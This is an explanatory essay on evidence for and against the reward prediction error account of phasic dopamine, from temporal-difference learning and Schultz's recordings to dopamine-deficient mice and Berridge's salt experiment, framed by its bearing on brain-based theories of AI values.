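# Challenges to the reward prediction error account of dopamine, and what they mean for alignment theories

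## The textbook account of dopamine as a reward prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that a few clusters of neurons in the midbrain release into much of the rest of the brain. It has a slowly changing background level and phasic changes, which are rises and dips that last from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. Neuroscientists have argued for decades about what the phasic changes do. The usual textbook answer is that they signal a reward prediction error (RPE), which is the reward an animal receives, or newly comes to expect, minus the reward it expected before. Dopamine cells fire faster when things turn out better than expected, slow down when things turn out worse, and keep firing at their usual rate when things turn out as expected. On this account, the brain uses the signal to learn what is worth having and how to get it.

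Computer scientists arrived at the same quantity separately. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference reinforcement learning, a method by which a program learns from its own errors in predicting reward. The two lines of work merged when Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys turned out to resemble the error term in that method. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, count the finding among the most replicated in neuroscience, but they expect the field to improve the framework substantially or to abandon it. By contrast, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in Nature Neuroscience, presents new experiments as reaffirming the temporal-difference account "against recent challenges".

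The dispute has consequences for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Two alignment theories explain learned values through reward learning in the brain. Shard theory, developed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, treats a person's values as influences on decisions left behind by past reinforcement. Steven Byrnes's programme concerns brain-like AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence that works on the brain's own principles. His post *Big picture of phasic dopamine* starts from an RPE-like signal in phasic dopamine and then lists complications. How much the new evidence weakens either theory depends on which part of the textbook account it undermines, so it helps to lay out the parts separately.

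### The cells and their targets

These dopamine neurons sit in two neighbouring regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra pars compacta. Their main target is the striatum, the input structure of the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei between the cortex and the brain's motor centres. The parts of the striatum that matter most are the nucleus accumbens at the bottom, the dorsal striatum above it, and the tail at the rear. The nucleus accumbens gets its dopamine mainly from the VTA, and the dorsal striatum mainly from the substantia nigra.

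The cortex, the outer sheet of the brain, sends fibres to all of these. According to Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Basal ganglia*, an online textbook chapter, the lower and inner parts of the striatum connect with frontal areas that process goals and their value, while the upper and outer parts connect with motor areas. The striatum sends output down to the motor centres and, through a relay called the thalamus, back up to the frontal cortex. The striatum's principal cells, the spiny projection neurons, receive the strongest dopamine input of any cells in the brain. They also clear dopamine unusually fast, so they can respond to a brief burst or dip as a distinct event.

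Researchers use electrodes to record the firing of single dopamine cells, or fibre photometry to measure dopamine itself. In fibre photometry, an optical fibre collects light from a sensor molecule that brightens when dopamine binds to it. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes how researchers switch the cells on or off with optogenetics. A virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into animals bred so that only their dopamine cells make the protein. Light then excites the cells if the protein is channelrhodopsin, or silences them if it is halorhodopsin.

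### Value and the temporal-difference error

Temporal-difference learning divides experience into states: the situations an animal passes through, which can be as fine as successive moments in a trial. Each state has a value. Starkweather and Uchida give the formal definition, the discounted sum of future reward:

V(s) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after that, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.95, delaying a reward of 1 by ten steps reduces its value to about 0.60.

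An animal does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them. Each time it moves from an old state to a new one, it can check its estimate for the old state against what has just happened. The mismatch is the temporal-difference (TD) error, δ:

δ = r + γV(new) − V(old)

In words: the reward that arrived on the move, plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old state. The animal then shifts its estimate for the old state by a fraction α of the error, the learning rate:

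V(old) ← V(old) + αδ

Temporal difference learning can update value estimates before the final outcome is known. A state can gain value because it leads to another state that already has some, which is how the method can assign value to a cue that comes long before any reward.

In a simple example, a cue is followed by a delay and then a reward of 1. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and all values begin at zero. The cue arrives at unpredictable times, so the value of the period before it stays at zero.

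| Trial | Error when the cue comes on | Error when the delay begins | Error when the reward arrives | Value of the cue afterwards | Value of the delay afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

On the first trial the reward is a complete surprise, so the error is 1, and half of it is added to the value of the delay. On the second trial the delay already predicts 0.5, so the reward produces an error of only 0.5. Entering the delay is now better than expected, and the resulting error of 0.5 gives the cue a value of 0.25. On the third trial the error at the reward shrinks to 0.25, and an error appears at the cue for the first time. The errors in each row add up to 1. Training moves the error earlier without changing the total, and after many more trials all of it occurs at the cue.

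If the reward fails to come after the third trial, the error dips to 0 − 0.875 = −0.875 at the moment the reward was due. Once the animal has fully learned the task, value is high during the delay but the error is zero, so the two differ most clearly while the animal waits for something it fully expects.

### Schultz's monkeys

Schultz began recording from single dopamine neurons in monkeys in the 1980s, well before anyone linked them to machine learning. In 1993 he and two colleagues recorded these neurons at successive steps as monkeys learned a delayed-response task, and in 1994 he and Mirenowicz reported how much the neurons' response to a reward depends on the reward being unpredictable. Meanwhile, Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski were working on a theory of how such neurons might support predictive learning. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague combined the recordings and the theory in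 a paper in Science.

The firing patterns match the table closely. As Dudhabhate and Costa summarise the paper, most of the neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted reward, no differently after a fully expected reward, and less when an expected reward failed to arrive. The changes are brief. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, a 2019 review, puts the increase at one or two hundred milliseconds. Schultz, Dayan and Montague proposed that the brain runs something like temporal-difference learning, with dopamine as the error term.

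"Most of the neurons" meant 55 to 80 per cent of the recorded cells, depending on the experiment. The rest behaved differently, and for some years they attracted less attention than they might have.

Later work reproduced the main result in rats, mice and people, using several ways of measuring dopamine. The pattern seems clearest in the pathway from the VTA to the nucleus accumbens, though it also appears elsewhere. A recent paper, *Reward-reset interval timing drives patch foraging decisions through neural state transitions*, reports that photometry signals in the dorsal striatum of foraging mice peaked about 300 milliseconds after each reward, and that the peak was larger when the reward came later in the animal's visit.

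### From correlation to cause

These findings show that dopamine activity resembles a reward prediction error, but not whether the brain learns from it. Testing that requires manipulating dopamine activity, and optogenetics made it possible to do this precisely.

Simple experiments match the account's predictions. Mice spend more time in the part of a box where light excites their dopamine cells. They will poke their noses into a hole or press a lever to get the light, and some keep pressing even when it comes with a foot shock, according to *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*. Silencing the cells has the opposite effect, and *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* points out that rodents do more of whatever reduces the silencing. But an animal might work for dopamine either because dopamine is a teaching signal or because the animal finds dopamine rewarding. Distinguishing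 these explanations requires a situation in which an ordinary reward produces no learning.

In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin trained rats until they had fully learned that a cue, A, predicted an outcome. He then presented A together with a new cue, X, followed by the same outcome. The rats learned almost nothing about X, even though the outcome always came just after it. This effect, called blocking, ruled out the idea that animals link whatever occurs close together. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 model explains blocking by making learning depend on an error, the difference between the outcome and the summed predictions of all the cues present. If A already predicts an outcome of 1, the error is 1 − 1 = 0, so the rats learn nothing about X. If the outcome is made larger, the error is no longer zero and the animals do learn about X, which is called unblocking.

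Steinberg and colleagues tested this account of dopamine in 2013 using a blocking procedure in rats. They stimulated dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived with the pair of cues. If dopamine signals the error, this stimulation should produce learning as a surprising reward would, even though the reward was expected. The rats did learn about the cue that should have been blocked. The researchers also stimulated the neurons during extinction, in which the reward stops coming and responding normally fades. The stimulation reduced this fading, as one would expect if it cancelled the negative error. Dudhabhate and Costa call the study an "instant classic", and it remains the best-known causal evidence for the account. Other groups have since silenced dopamine neurons to imitate a negative error.

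However, the light might make the food more rewarding. A better reward than expected would also produce an error and unblock learning, so dopamine could supply the reward's value while some other mechanism computes the error. *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques* (2016) leaves the same ambiguity. Monkeys chose between two cues for the same juice, one of which also came with dopamine stimulation. The paper's conclusion that stimulation adds reward value to a cue fits either interpretation.

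Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025) wrote in *Dopamine and learning*, a commentary published in Current Biology in August 2025, that a new study confirms that dopamine drives learning by generating a prediction error and not simply by changing the perceived value of the reward. The study appears to be the published form of a November 2022 preprint by Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022), *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*, whose design rules out a change in perceived value as the sole explanation.

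They reasoned that an animal can learn to expect extra value, just as it learns to expect food. The test is therefore to give the light from the beginning, while the rat is learning about cue A. If light plus food is merely a richer reward, the rat will already expect that reward by the time X is added, and X will stay blocked. If the light directly produces a prediction error, no amount of earlier experience will make the rat expect that error, and X will be unblocked.

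They first repeated the standard result in 15 rats. Cue A led to two sucrose pellets and cue B to nothing. In the next phase, the cue pairs AX, AY and BZ all led to pellets. The light came on with the food after AX, but between trials after AY. They then presented X, Y and Z alone and measured the share of time each rat spent at the food port. That share was about 10 percentage points lower for Y than for the control cue Z, which is blocking, and about the same for X as for Z.

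The decisive experiment used 36 rats in four groups (one figure legend gives 44). The critical group got the light with the food in both phases, after A alone and then after AX. A second group got the same light but had no light-sensitive protein, a third got the light between trials, and a fourth got it between trials in the first phase and with the food after the control pair in the second. The critical group responded almost equally to X and Z, with a difference of 0.4 points, while every other group responded less to X than to Z by 10 points or more. Stimulation in the first phase had therefore not weakened its effect in the second. The fourth group responded no more to Z than the others did, which Usypchuk and colleagues take as a sign that the light had not made the food more valuable.

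They backed the argument with two versions of the TD equation, in which η, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the stimulation. If stimulation is worth, it adds to the reward:

δ = r + η + γV(new) − V(old)

The value of A can grow to match r + η, and then the error is zero. If stimulation is error, it partly replaces the cells' own calculation:

δ = (1 − η)(r + γV(new) − V(old)) + η

At full strength, η = 1, the error is 1 on every trial whatever the animal has learned.

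At lower strengths, the second equation gives a less clear-cut result than the text around it suggests. If nothing of value follows the reward, the error reaches zero when the value of A is r + η/(1 − η). For a reward of 1 and η = 0.5 that is 2, so with enough training the animal would come to expect even an injected error, and blocking would return. The experiment therefore separates the two hypotheses only if the light more or less overwhelms the neurons' own activity. It may well have done so, since each train of pulses lasted two seconds, at least ten times as long as a natural burst. Strong artificial stimulation, then, acts as an error in this setting, but extending this to the smaller, shorter bursts of ordinary life takes a further inference. Usypchuk and colleagues also caution that separate groups of dopamine neurons might carry error and worth, and that stimulation may work as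 a reward when animals have to act to get it. Their subtitle's reference to settling the debate is a little strong.

Experimenters have also silenced dopamine in rats at the start of cue A when A appeared with X. If the burst at A were A's prediction of reward, removing it would leave the reward unpredicted, and the rats would learn to associate X with reward. If the burst is a prediction error, the prediction itself is stored elsewhere and X should stay blocked, which is what happened. Together, the two results are good evidence that dopamine in these procedures signals a prediction error rather than a cue's learned value.

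### The critic and the actor

An error in predicting reward improves predictions. It does not tell an animal what to do. Reinforcement learning deals with this through the actor-critic system, which uses one error for two jobs. The critic learns the value of each state. The actor learns how strongly to favour each action in each state. After each step both adjust by the same δ:

critic: V(state) ← V(state) + αδ

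actor: preference(state, action) ← preference(state, action) + βδ

where β is the actor's own learning rate. Say a mouse is in a box whose value, from mixed past experience, stands at 0.4. It presses the left lever, gets a reward of 1, and the trial ends. The error is 0.6. With both learning rates at 0.5, the box gains 0.3 in value and the mouse's preference for the left lever rises by 0.3. Had there been no reward, the error would have been −0.4 and both would have dropped by 0.2. The actor never deals with reward as such. It learns only from the amount by which things went better or worse than the critic forecast, so an action that pays exactly what was expected gains nothing, however good the pay.

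In 1995 Houk and colleagues, and separately Barto, mapped this scheme onto the basal ganglia. In the version now in common use, the nucleus accumbens and neighbouring ventral striatum hold the critic's values, dopamine neurons compute the error, and the dorsal striatum, especially its outer part, is the actor. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience describes how the actor could learn through two kinds of spiny projection neuron, named D1 and D2 after their dopamine receptors. D1 cells reduce the basal ganglia's inhibition of movement, and so favour an action, while D2 cells increase that inhibition. A burst of dopamine strengthens the active connections from the cortex onto D1 cells and weakens those onto D2 cells, and a dip does the reverse. A burst therefore makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done, which is the law of effect that Edward Thorndike derived from cats in puzzle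 boxes around the start of the twentieth century.

Mouse work from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard suggests that the error comes from a loop between D1 cells in the accumbens and the dopamine neurons, as Mesa (2026) reports in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*.

There is less evidence for the mapping than its popularity suggests. Pan Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) call a similar mapping "prominent, but incompletely tested". In that version, VTA dopamine builds state values in the accumbens and substantia nigra dopamine builds action values in the dorsal striatum. An action value estimates how much reward will follow an action, whereas an actor's preference only determines how readily the animal takes it. Experimenters do not always distinguish the two, and behaviour alone is often not enough to tell them apart.

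### Five claims

The textbook account combines five claims that people tend to accept or reject together, although they are logically separate. For example, dopamine could signal a prediction error that covers more than reward.

1. Dopamine is one signal sent everywhere. At any moment every dopamine neuron carries the same number, and every target receives it. Lee, Engelhard and colleagues, in *A vector reward prediction error model explains dopaminergic heterogeneity*, state the assumption as a "scalar, global signal", a scalar being a single number, and report recordings that contradict it. One of them, Nathaniel Daw, had at first relied on the standard model: The Transmitter recounts that when Ben Engelhard brought him puzzling data from mice in a complex task, Daw advised him to fit them to the RPE model. Mere differences in strength between cells would do the claim little harm, since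 a loud copy and a quiet copy carry the same message. What counts against it is a difference in kind: one region where dopamine rises at an event while it falls in another, or cells that respond to things unrelated to reward.

2. Dopamine is an error and not a level of value. Once an animal has learned a task, each step towards the reward should be old news and dopamine should stay flat, however high the value climbs. A steady rise in dopamine as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects would therefore count against the claim, unless the animal is in some doubt about where it stands, or the value rises more steeply than the discount factor allows for.

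3. Dopamine is about value only. The error concerns how much reward, and nothing else about it. To test this, an experimenter can swap one food for another that the animal likes equally well. The value error is zero, so a burst of dopamine at the swap would be evidence against the claim. So would a role for dopamine in learning that one neutral event follows another, with no reward in sight. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* is an example from rats, and its title gives the verdict.

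4. The brain computes the error by predicting forward from each state. The animal asks, in effect, what comes next from here, and revises the answer as it goes. A rival possibility is that it starts from a reward and looks back for what preceded it. To tell the two apart, an experimenter might leave the cue and its consequences exactly as they were and add extra rewards that nothing announces. Looking back, the cue now precedes a smaller share of the rewards and should matter less. A fall in the dopamine response to the cue would seem to favour the backward view, but it is not enough by itself. Free rewards also raise the value of the waiting period, and the error at the cue is the cue's discounted value minus that of the waiting period, so a forward learner predicts a fall too. The evidence has to show a change of a size or timing that no reasonable set of states can reproduce.

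5. Dopamine is a teaching signal for a critic and an actor. Its effects on behaviour should come through learning, and so show up from the next occasion onwards. Three kinds of observation would tell against this: animals that learn about rewards normally without dopamine, dopamine that changes what an animal does at once, before it has had anything to learn from, and dopamine in the dorsal striatum that follows actions regardless of whether they pay. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, argue for an immediate effect on behaviour on top of the teaching one. Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, go further. They measured the small forces that head-fixed mice exert during a reward task, and they attribute the dopamine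 signals to the animals' performance and not to learning at all.

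## Wanting, liking and learning in mice without dopamine

If dopamine is a teaching signal, an animal without it should struggle to learn about rewards. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since at least 1998 that such an animal can still learn where food is and enjoy eating it, but will not be motivated to go and get it.

In *Dissecting components of reward*, Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge argue that the word "reward" covers three processes that researchers ought to measure separately. Liking is the pleasure of the reward itself, such as the taste of sugar. Learning covers the associations and predictions an animal forms about the reward. Wanting, or incentive salience, is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts. They claim that dopamine serves wanting. On their account, a tone that predicts food is at first only information, and dopamine makes it grab the animal's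 attention and draw the animal in.

Wanting, liking and learning each need their own measure. Researchers measure liking by filming the animal's face. Rats and mice stick out their tongues rhythmically when they taste sugar and gape when they taste bitter quinine, much as human infants and monkeys do. Researchers measure wanting by how directly an animal heads for a reward or how hard it works to get one. Learning is harder to measure, because an animal that knows where the food is but has no urge to fetch it behaves just like one that doesn't know where the food is.

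Berridge and Aldridge restate the idea using types of utility from behavioural economics, including predicted utility (how good someone expects a thing to be), experienced utility (how good it turns out to be) and decision utility (how strongly the person chooses it). Incentive salience is a form of decision utility. Temporal-difference learning usually uses a single number, the value V, for both prediction and decision, so in these models an animal pursues a state exactly as much as it expects reward from it. If Berridge is right, pursuit can change while the prediction stays the same.

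### Mice that cannot make dopamine

Richard Palmiter's laboratory at the University of Washington bred mice whose dopamine neurons survive but lack a working gene for tyrosine hydroxylase, an enzyme needed to make dopamine. *Feeding behavior in dopamine-deficient mice* (Szczypka, Rainey and colleagues, 1999) describes pups that are normal at birth, then move and eat less and less, and starve to death at about three weeks even with palatable food in the cage. A daily injection of L-DOPA, a standard Parkinson's drug that the body converts into dopamine, raises striatal dopamine to about a tenth of normal for a few hours. The mice then run around and eat enough to last until the next dose.

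Mice without dopamine might starve because they want nothing, because they can hardly move, or because they get no pleasure from food. Cannon and Palmiter (2003) tested the last possibility in *Reward without Dopamine* by counting licks with a computerised spout. The mice still preferred sucrose to water, and they also preferred saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. Sweetness therefore still affected what they drank once they were drinking, but a preference is not equivalent to a facial reaction to taste, and it is little evidence of how intense the pleasure is.

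Learning was harder to test, because mice that barely move cannot run a maze. Caffeine gets these mice moving and eating without restoring dopamine. In *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, Siobhan Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005) trained caffeinated mice in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. (The salt experiment below is by a third Robinson, Mike.) The mice picked arms at random. When they entered the correct one, they ate all the food, though they took about three times as long to approach it as mice on L-DOPA.

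At that stage the experiment seemed to show a failure to learn. The researchers then gave the same mice L-DOPA and put them back in the maze. The mice chose the baited arm on the first day, so they had apparently learned its location without dopamine but had lacked whatever they needed to act on it. Berridge's comment, *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), concludes that reward learning doesn't need dopamine, at least in mutant mice given caffeine.

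Morphine gave a similar result. The mice received the drug in one compartment of a box and later spent more time there, a test known as conditioned place preference. *Morphine reward in dopamine deficient mice* reports a robust preference whether the mice had caffeine or L-DOPA during the test. The mice given caffeine were without dopamine during both learning and testing, so L-DOPA given at the test cannot explain their learning.

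The same laboratory later found a task that dopamine-deficient mice could not learn without L-DOPA. In *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006) gave ten of these mice L-DOPA and taught them that pressing either of two levers produced a food pellet. They then changed the task so that only the lever under a blinking light produced a pellet, and pressing the other caused a 20-second timeout. Five mice received L-DOPA before each of 12 daily sessions, and five received caffeine. The L-DOPA group came to prefer the rewarded lever, while the caffeine group showed no preference.

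As in the maze, all the mice then got L-DOPA for another 12 sessions. If the mice given caffeine had already learned the rule without showing it, they should have favoured the rewarded lever at once. Instead they improved gradually, as if new to the task, although their learning curve was steeper than that of the first L-DOPA group. Siobhan Robinson and colleagues concede that the steeper curve may mean the mice had learned something on caffeine. With five animals in a group, it is hard to say how much.

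The paper gives two explanations, and the data don't show which is right. On caffeine, the mice pressed the lever, wandered round the chamber and found the pellet later, taking longer as the days went on, whereas on L-DOPA they reached it within five seconds on average. The lever may never have become attractive to the mice, as Berridge would say. Or the delay between press and pellet may have been too long for them to connect the two, in which case weak motivation caused the poor learning.

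### What caffeine and L-DOPA leave open

Caffeine does more than wake a mouse up. It blocks adenosine receptors, and one type of these is plentiful on the D2 cells of the striatum, which hold actions back. Blocking it probably pushes D2 cells in the same direction as dopamine would, so a caffeinated mouse may have part of dopamine's effect without the dopamine. That weakens any claim that the maze result came from a brain with no substitute for dopamine. It does less to support the textbook account, because caffeine lasts for hours and cannot produce a burst at the moment a mouse finds food, so it did not broadcast a prediction error. The 2006 paper acknowledges that caffeine could also have interfered with learning in the lever task by making the mice more anxious or more inclined to explore.

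The mice's daily L-DOPA raises a different problem. They need it to survive, and in the lever experiment they got a maintenance dose several hours after each session. Dopamine was therefore absent during training but present later that day, when the brain might still have been consolidating the memory. The proposed teaching mechanism, however, needs dopamine to arrive promptly. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, a 2025 review, describes work by Yagishita and colleagues in which dopamine enlarged a connection in the striatum only if it came within two seconds after the input from the cortex was active. A dose hours later cannot have acted as a reward prediction error for a choice in the maze, though it may have helped to preserve a memory that some other mechanism formed.

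A defender of the textbook account can accept most of this, because the account makes dopamine the teaching signal for the basal ganglia, not the whole brain. Memory for places depends heavily on the hippocampus, so a mouse might learn which arm holds food, or which compartment is paired with morphine, without its striatum learning anything. Choosing between two levers is closer to what the actor in an actor-critic system is supposed to learn, and the mice without dopamine failed at it.

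In 2009, Larry Zweifel, Palmiter and colleagues tried to avoid the drugs by removing a glutamate receptor (the NMDA receptor) from dopamine neurons only. The neurons kept firing at their steady background rate but largely lost the ability to fire in bursts. The mice could move about and eat, but they were impaired on many learned tasks, especially learning about cues that predicted rewarding or unpleasant events. This suggests that background firing keeps an animal active enough to pursue anything at all, while bursts let it learn about cues. However, the mutation weakened the bursts without abolishing them, and because it was permanent, the rest of the brain had time to adjust to the receptor's absence.

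Work from Palmiter's laboratory in 2014 is a more direct problem for Berridge. The mice had only about 5 per cent of the normal dopamine in the striatum. The researchers paired a cue with food and watched for conditioned approaches to the cue or to the place where the food arrives. The mice were severely impaired at learning these responses, and L-DOPA reduced the impairment. Once the mice had learned, the researchers stopped the L-DOPA. If dopamine supplied the cue's pull moment by moment, the approaches should have collapsed on the first day without the drug. Instead, they faded gradually over the following sessions, which looks more like a learned response wearing off than a motive disappearing. The remaining 5 per cent of dopamine may have been enough to sustain an established response, so the result is not conclusive, but it is the reverse of what the T-maze results suggested.

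The location of the dopamine also mattered. Deficient mice acquired the approach responses when the researchers used a virus to restore dopamine to the ventral striatum alone, but not when they restored it to the dorsal striatum alone. In the 2006 paper, though, 13 mice with dopamine restored mainly to the dorsal striatum learned to choose the lever that delivered food as well as 11 normal mice did. Seven of them then worked as hard as seven normal mice when the number of presses required for food rose, eventually to 300 for six pellets. This split roughly matches the textbook mapping, which places learning about cues in the ventral striatum and learning about actions in the dorsal striatum. The lever results are harder to reconcile with the view that all wanting depends on the nucleus accumbens, since these mice worked for food with little dopamine there.

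### Mice with too much dopamine

Raising dopamine instead of removing it avoids the problem of keeping the animals alive. Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher "Wanting" But Not "Liking" for Sweet Rewards*, used mice with 10 per cent of the normal amount of the dopamine transporter, the protein that clears released dopamine. Dopamine outside the cells was 70 per cent above normal. Twelve mutants and twelve ordinary mice took three tests.

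In their home cages the mutants ate 21 per cent more food than ordinary mice, drank about 15 per cent more water and weighed about 6 per cent more. The researchers then tested the mice on a straight runway with a piece of sweet breakfast cereal at the far end, moving the start further from the cereal over successive sessions, up to 75 centimetres. The mutants reached their best time by session 10, when the ordinary mice were about halfway there. The ordinary mice caught up by sessions 12 and 13.

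The researchers broke the runs down to find out why. Excluding pauses and detours, the two groups ran at similar speeds. But the mutants left the start box sooner, paused 1.3 times per trial against 15.2 for ordinary mice, and turned back 2.5 times against 12.5. Curiosity cannot explain the difference, because the mutants explored more than ordinary mice in an unfamiliar chamber but less in the runway, where they knew there was cereal.

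In the third test, the mice drank sucrose at three concentrations, and the researchers scored their reactions in the five seconds after each bout of drinking. Sweeter solutions produced more tongue protrusions and paw licks, so the measure worked. The mutants showed no more of these reactions than the other mice, and fewer at the highest concentration. Extra dopamine had made the mice want the cereal more, but there was no sign that sugar tasted better to them. This is the clearest separation of wanting from liking in this line of work, and few defenders of the prediction-error account would dispute it, since nothing in that account implies that dopamine is pleasure.

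The results do not clearly separate wanting from learning. The mutants mastered the runway in fewer trials, as they would if they learned better. Peciña and colleagues leave the question open, and note that the mutation was known to raise the background level of dopamine, not the brief bursts that are supposed to carry the prediction error. They also suggest that wanting could speed up learning, since an animal that pays more attention to a cue will learn more about it.

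*Putting desire on a budget*, a review, explains the same behaviour without incentive salience, arguing that dopamine controls how much energy an animal is prepared to use. When food is free, changing dopamine does not change which food an animal prefers. When the better food takes effort to get, more dopamine makes the animal more willing to work for it. The two accounts predict much the same behaviour in the runway. They differ when both foods are free, because incentive salience should then magnify the appeal of the tastier one. The review's evidence on this point goes against Berridge's account.

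Evidence from normal rats supports a role for dopamine in motivation, at least when a cue prompts the animal to act. In *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*, 60 rats learned over eight days that a two-minute sound meant an average of four food pellets. The researchers then inhibited dopamine neurons, either throughout the system or only at their endings in the accumbens or the frontal cortex. The pathway to the accumbens and its neighbours was necessary for seeking food in response to the cue, but not for collecting food that had arrived. This matches the behaviour of the dopamine-deficient mice, which ate food they happened to find.

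### Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

All the animals so far had abnormal dopamine. A natural difference between healthy rats allows a cleaner test. A lever slides out of the wall for a few seconds, and then a pellet drops into a tray whether or not the rat presses the lever. Some rats, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and gnaw it. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the tray and wait. Both groups learn that the lever predicts food, since both respond to it more reliably as training goes on, but the lever itself becomes attractive only to the sign-trackers.

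In 2011 Shelly Flagel, Terry Robinson and colleagues measured dopamine in the accumbens of rats from two lines they had selectively bred, one mostly sign-trackers and the other mostly goal-trackers. In the sign-trackers, the dopamine response moved from the pellet to the lever over training, as Schultz's work with monkeys would predict. The goal-trackers learned to approach the tray just as reliably, but their dopamine response did not shift in this way. The researchers also gave rats a drug throughout their training that blocks dopamine receptors, then tested them without it. The sign-trackers had not learned to approach the lever, but the goal-trackers had learned to approach the tray.

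This is a serious problem for the claim that dopamine teaches all predictions of reward. The goal-trackers could predict the pellet, so the textbook error signal should have shifted from the pellet to the lever in their brains too. But the measurements came from one part of the accumbens, so a normal error signal could have been present elsewhere. The goal-trackers might also have learned in another way, for example by forming an explicit expectation of a pellet in the tray instead of attaching a value to the lever. In that case, the textbook account would still describe one kind of learning, the kind that makes cues attractive.

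Berridge takes the result to mean that dopamine makes the lever attractive, but the drug experiment shows that sign-trackers needed dopamine to *acquire* their response. They would also need it if dopamine were a learning signal that attaches value to cues. Berridge's view better fits what happens after training. *Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine D1-Receptor-Expressing Neurons Control the Acquisition of Sign-Tracking* cites evidence that the dopamine burst at the cue shrinks with long practice, yet approach still depends on dopamine in the accumbens, even though the animals should have little left to learn by then.

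### The Dead Sea salt experiment

In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge published an experiment in which learning could not explain the change in behaviour. Their rats had never been short of salt. From time to time a lever slid out of the wall along with a sound and stayed out for eight seconds. As it withdrew, a device squirted water several times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats found the salt water disgusting and came to avoid the lever, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall.

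The researchers then injected two drugs that make the body act as if it badly lacked salt. The next time the lever came out, with no salt water following it, the rats went straight to it, climbed on it and gnawed it. They had never tasted salt while needing it, and the lever had never led to anything they liked.

A stored value cannot produce this behavior. Suppose the salt is worth −1 to a well-fed rat and there is no discounting. After enough training, the lever also has a value of −1. Now the rat needs salt, which would be worth +1 if the rat tasted it. But temporal-difference learning changes the lever's value only after a prediction error, which requires an experience. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first taste of salt in the new condition gives an error of 1 − (−1) = 2 and raises the lever's value from −1 to 0. The second gives an error of 1 and raises the value to 0.5. The rat should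 therefore avoid the lever until it has tasted the salt at least once and approach it only after the second taste, but the real rats approached it before the first.

Nothing in the rat's history could give the lever a positive value, even if "lever while short of salt" counts as a new state, different from "lever while well fed". The rat has never been in the new state, so the state's value is zero, or negative if the rat generalises from the old one.

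Jun Zhang, Berridge and colleagues had already proposed a fix in 2009. They had recordings from the ventral pallidum, a nucleus that receives signals from the accumbens, in which cells began to fire strongly at a cue for salt as soon as rats needed salt. In their model the brain recomputes a cue's motivational value at the moment the cue appears:

Ṽ(cue) = r̃(r, κ) + γV(next)

r is the reward the animal has learned to associate with the cue, V(next) is the stored value of what follows, and κ (kappa) stands for the state of the body and brain. κ is 1 when that state has not changed since training. Hunger, thirst, salt need or a dopamine system sensitised by drugs raises it above 1, and fullness lowers it below 1. The function r̃ combines κ with the learned reward. One version multiplies them, κ × r, so a κ of 2 makes a cue for food worth 1 act like a cue for food worth 2. The other version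 adds the logarithm of κ, r + log κ.

Only the second version works for salt. Multiplying −1 by a larger κ gives a more negative number, so a stronger appetite would make the lever more repulsive. Adding the natural logarithm of κ can make the value positive. If κ rises to 5, its logarithm is about 1.6, and −1 + 1.6 = 0.6, so the lever becomes attractive at once. The calculation has no learning rate, and the stored value stays at −1. If the rat's salt balance recovers, κ returns to 1 and the lever becomes repulsive again.

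This flexibility depends on two assumptions. First, the change in κ must apply only to cues for salt, or a rat that needed salt would be drawn just as suddenly to a cue for something else unpleasant. The brain must therefore store what the lever predicts, a salty taste, and not only how good or bad it was. Second, something must already encode that salt is good for an animal that lacks it. Steven Byrnes locates this knowledge in innate circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Peter Dayan, who co-wrote the 1997 paper that tied dopamine to temporal-difference learning, accepted the main point in a 2014 paper with Berridge, a large concession from the temporal-difference side. They concluded that even simple responses to cues can draw on the current state of the body and a model of the world, meaning knowledge of what leads to what.

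It is less certain that dopamine carries the sudden change. Robinson and Berridge did not record dopamine release. Jackson Cone, Mitchell Roitman and colleagues recorded it in 2016, in the accumbens of rats that lacked sodium. Dopamine rose at the taste of strong salt water the first time the rats needed salt, but it rose at a cue for salt only after they had had extensive experience of the salt while they needed it. After that, the response to the cue appeared or vanished with the rats' current need. So bodily state does change dopamine signals without new learning, as the Zhang model requires, but in this experiment the cue signal had to be learned first. Something other than an accumbens dopamine burst may have made Robinson and Berridge's rats run to the lever.

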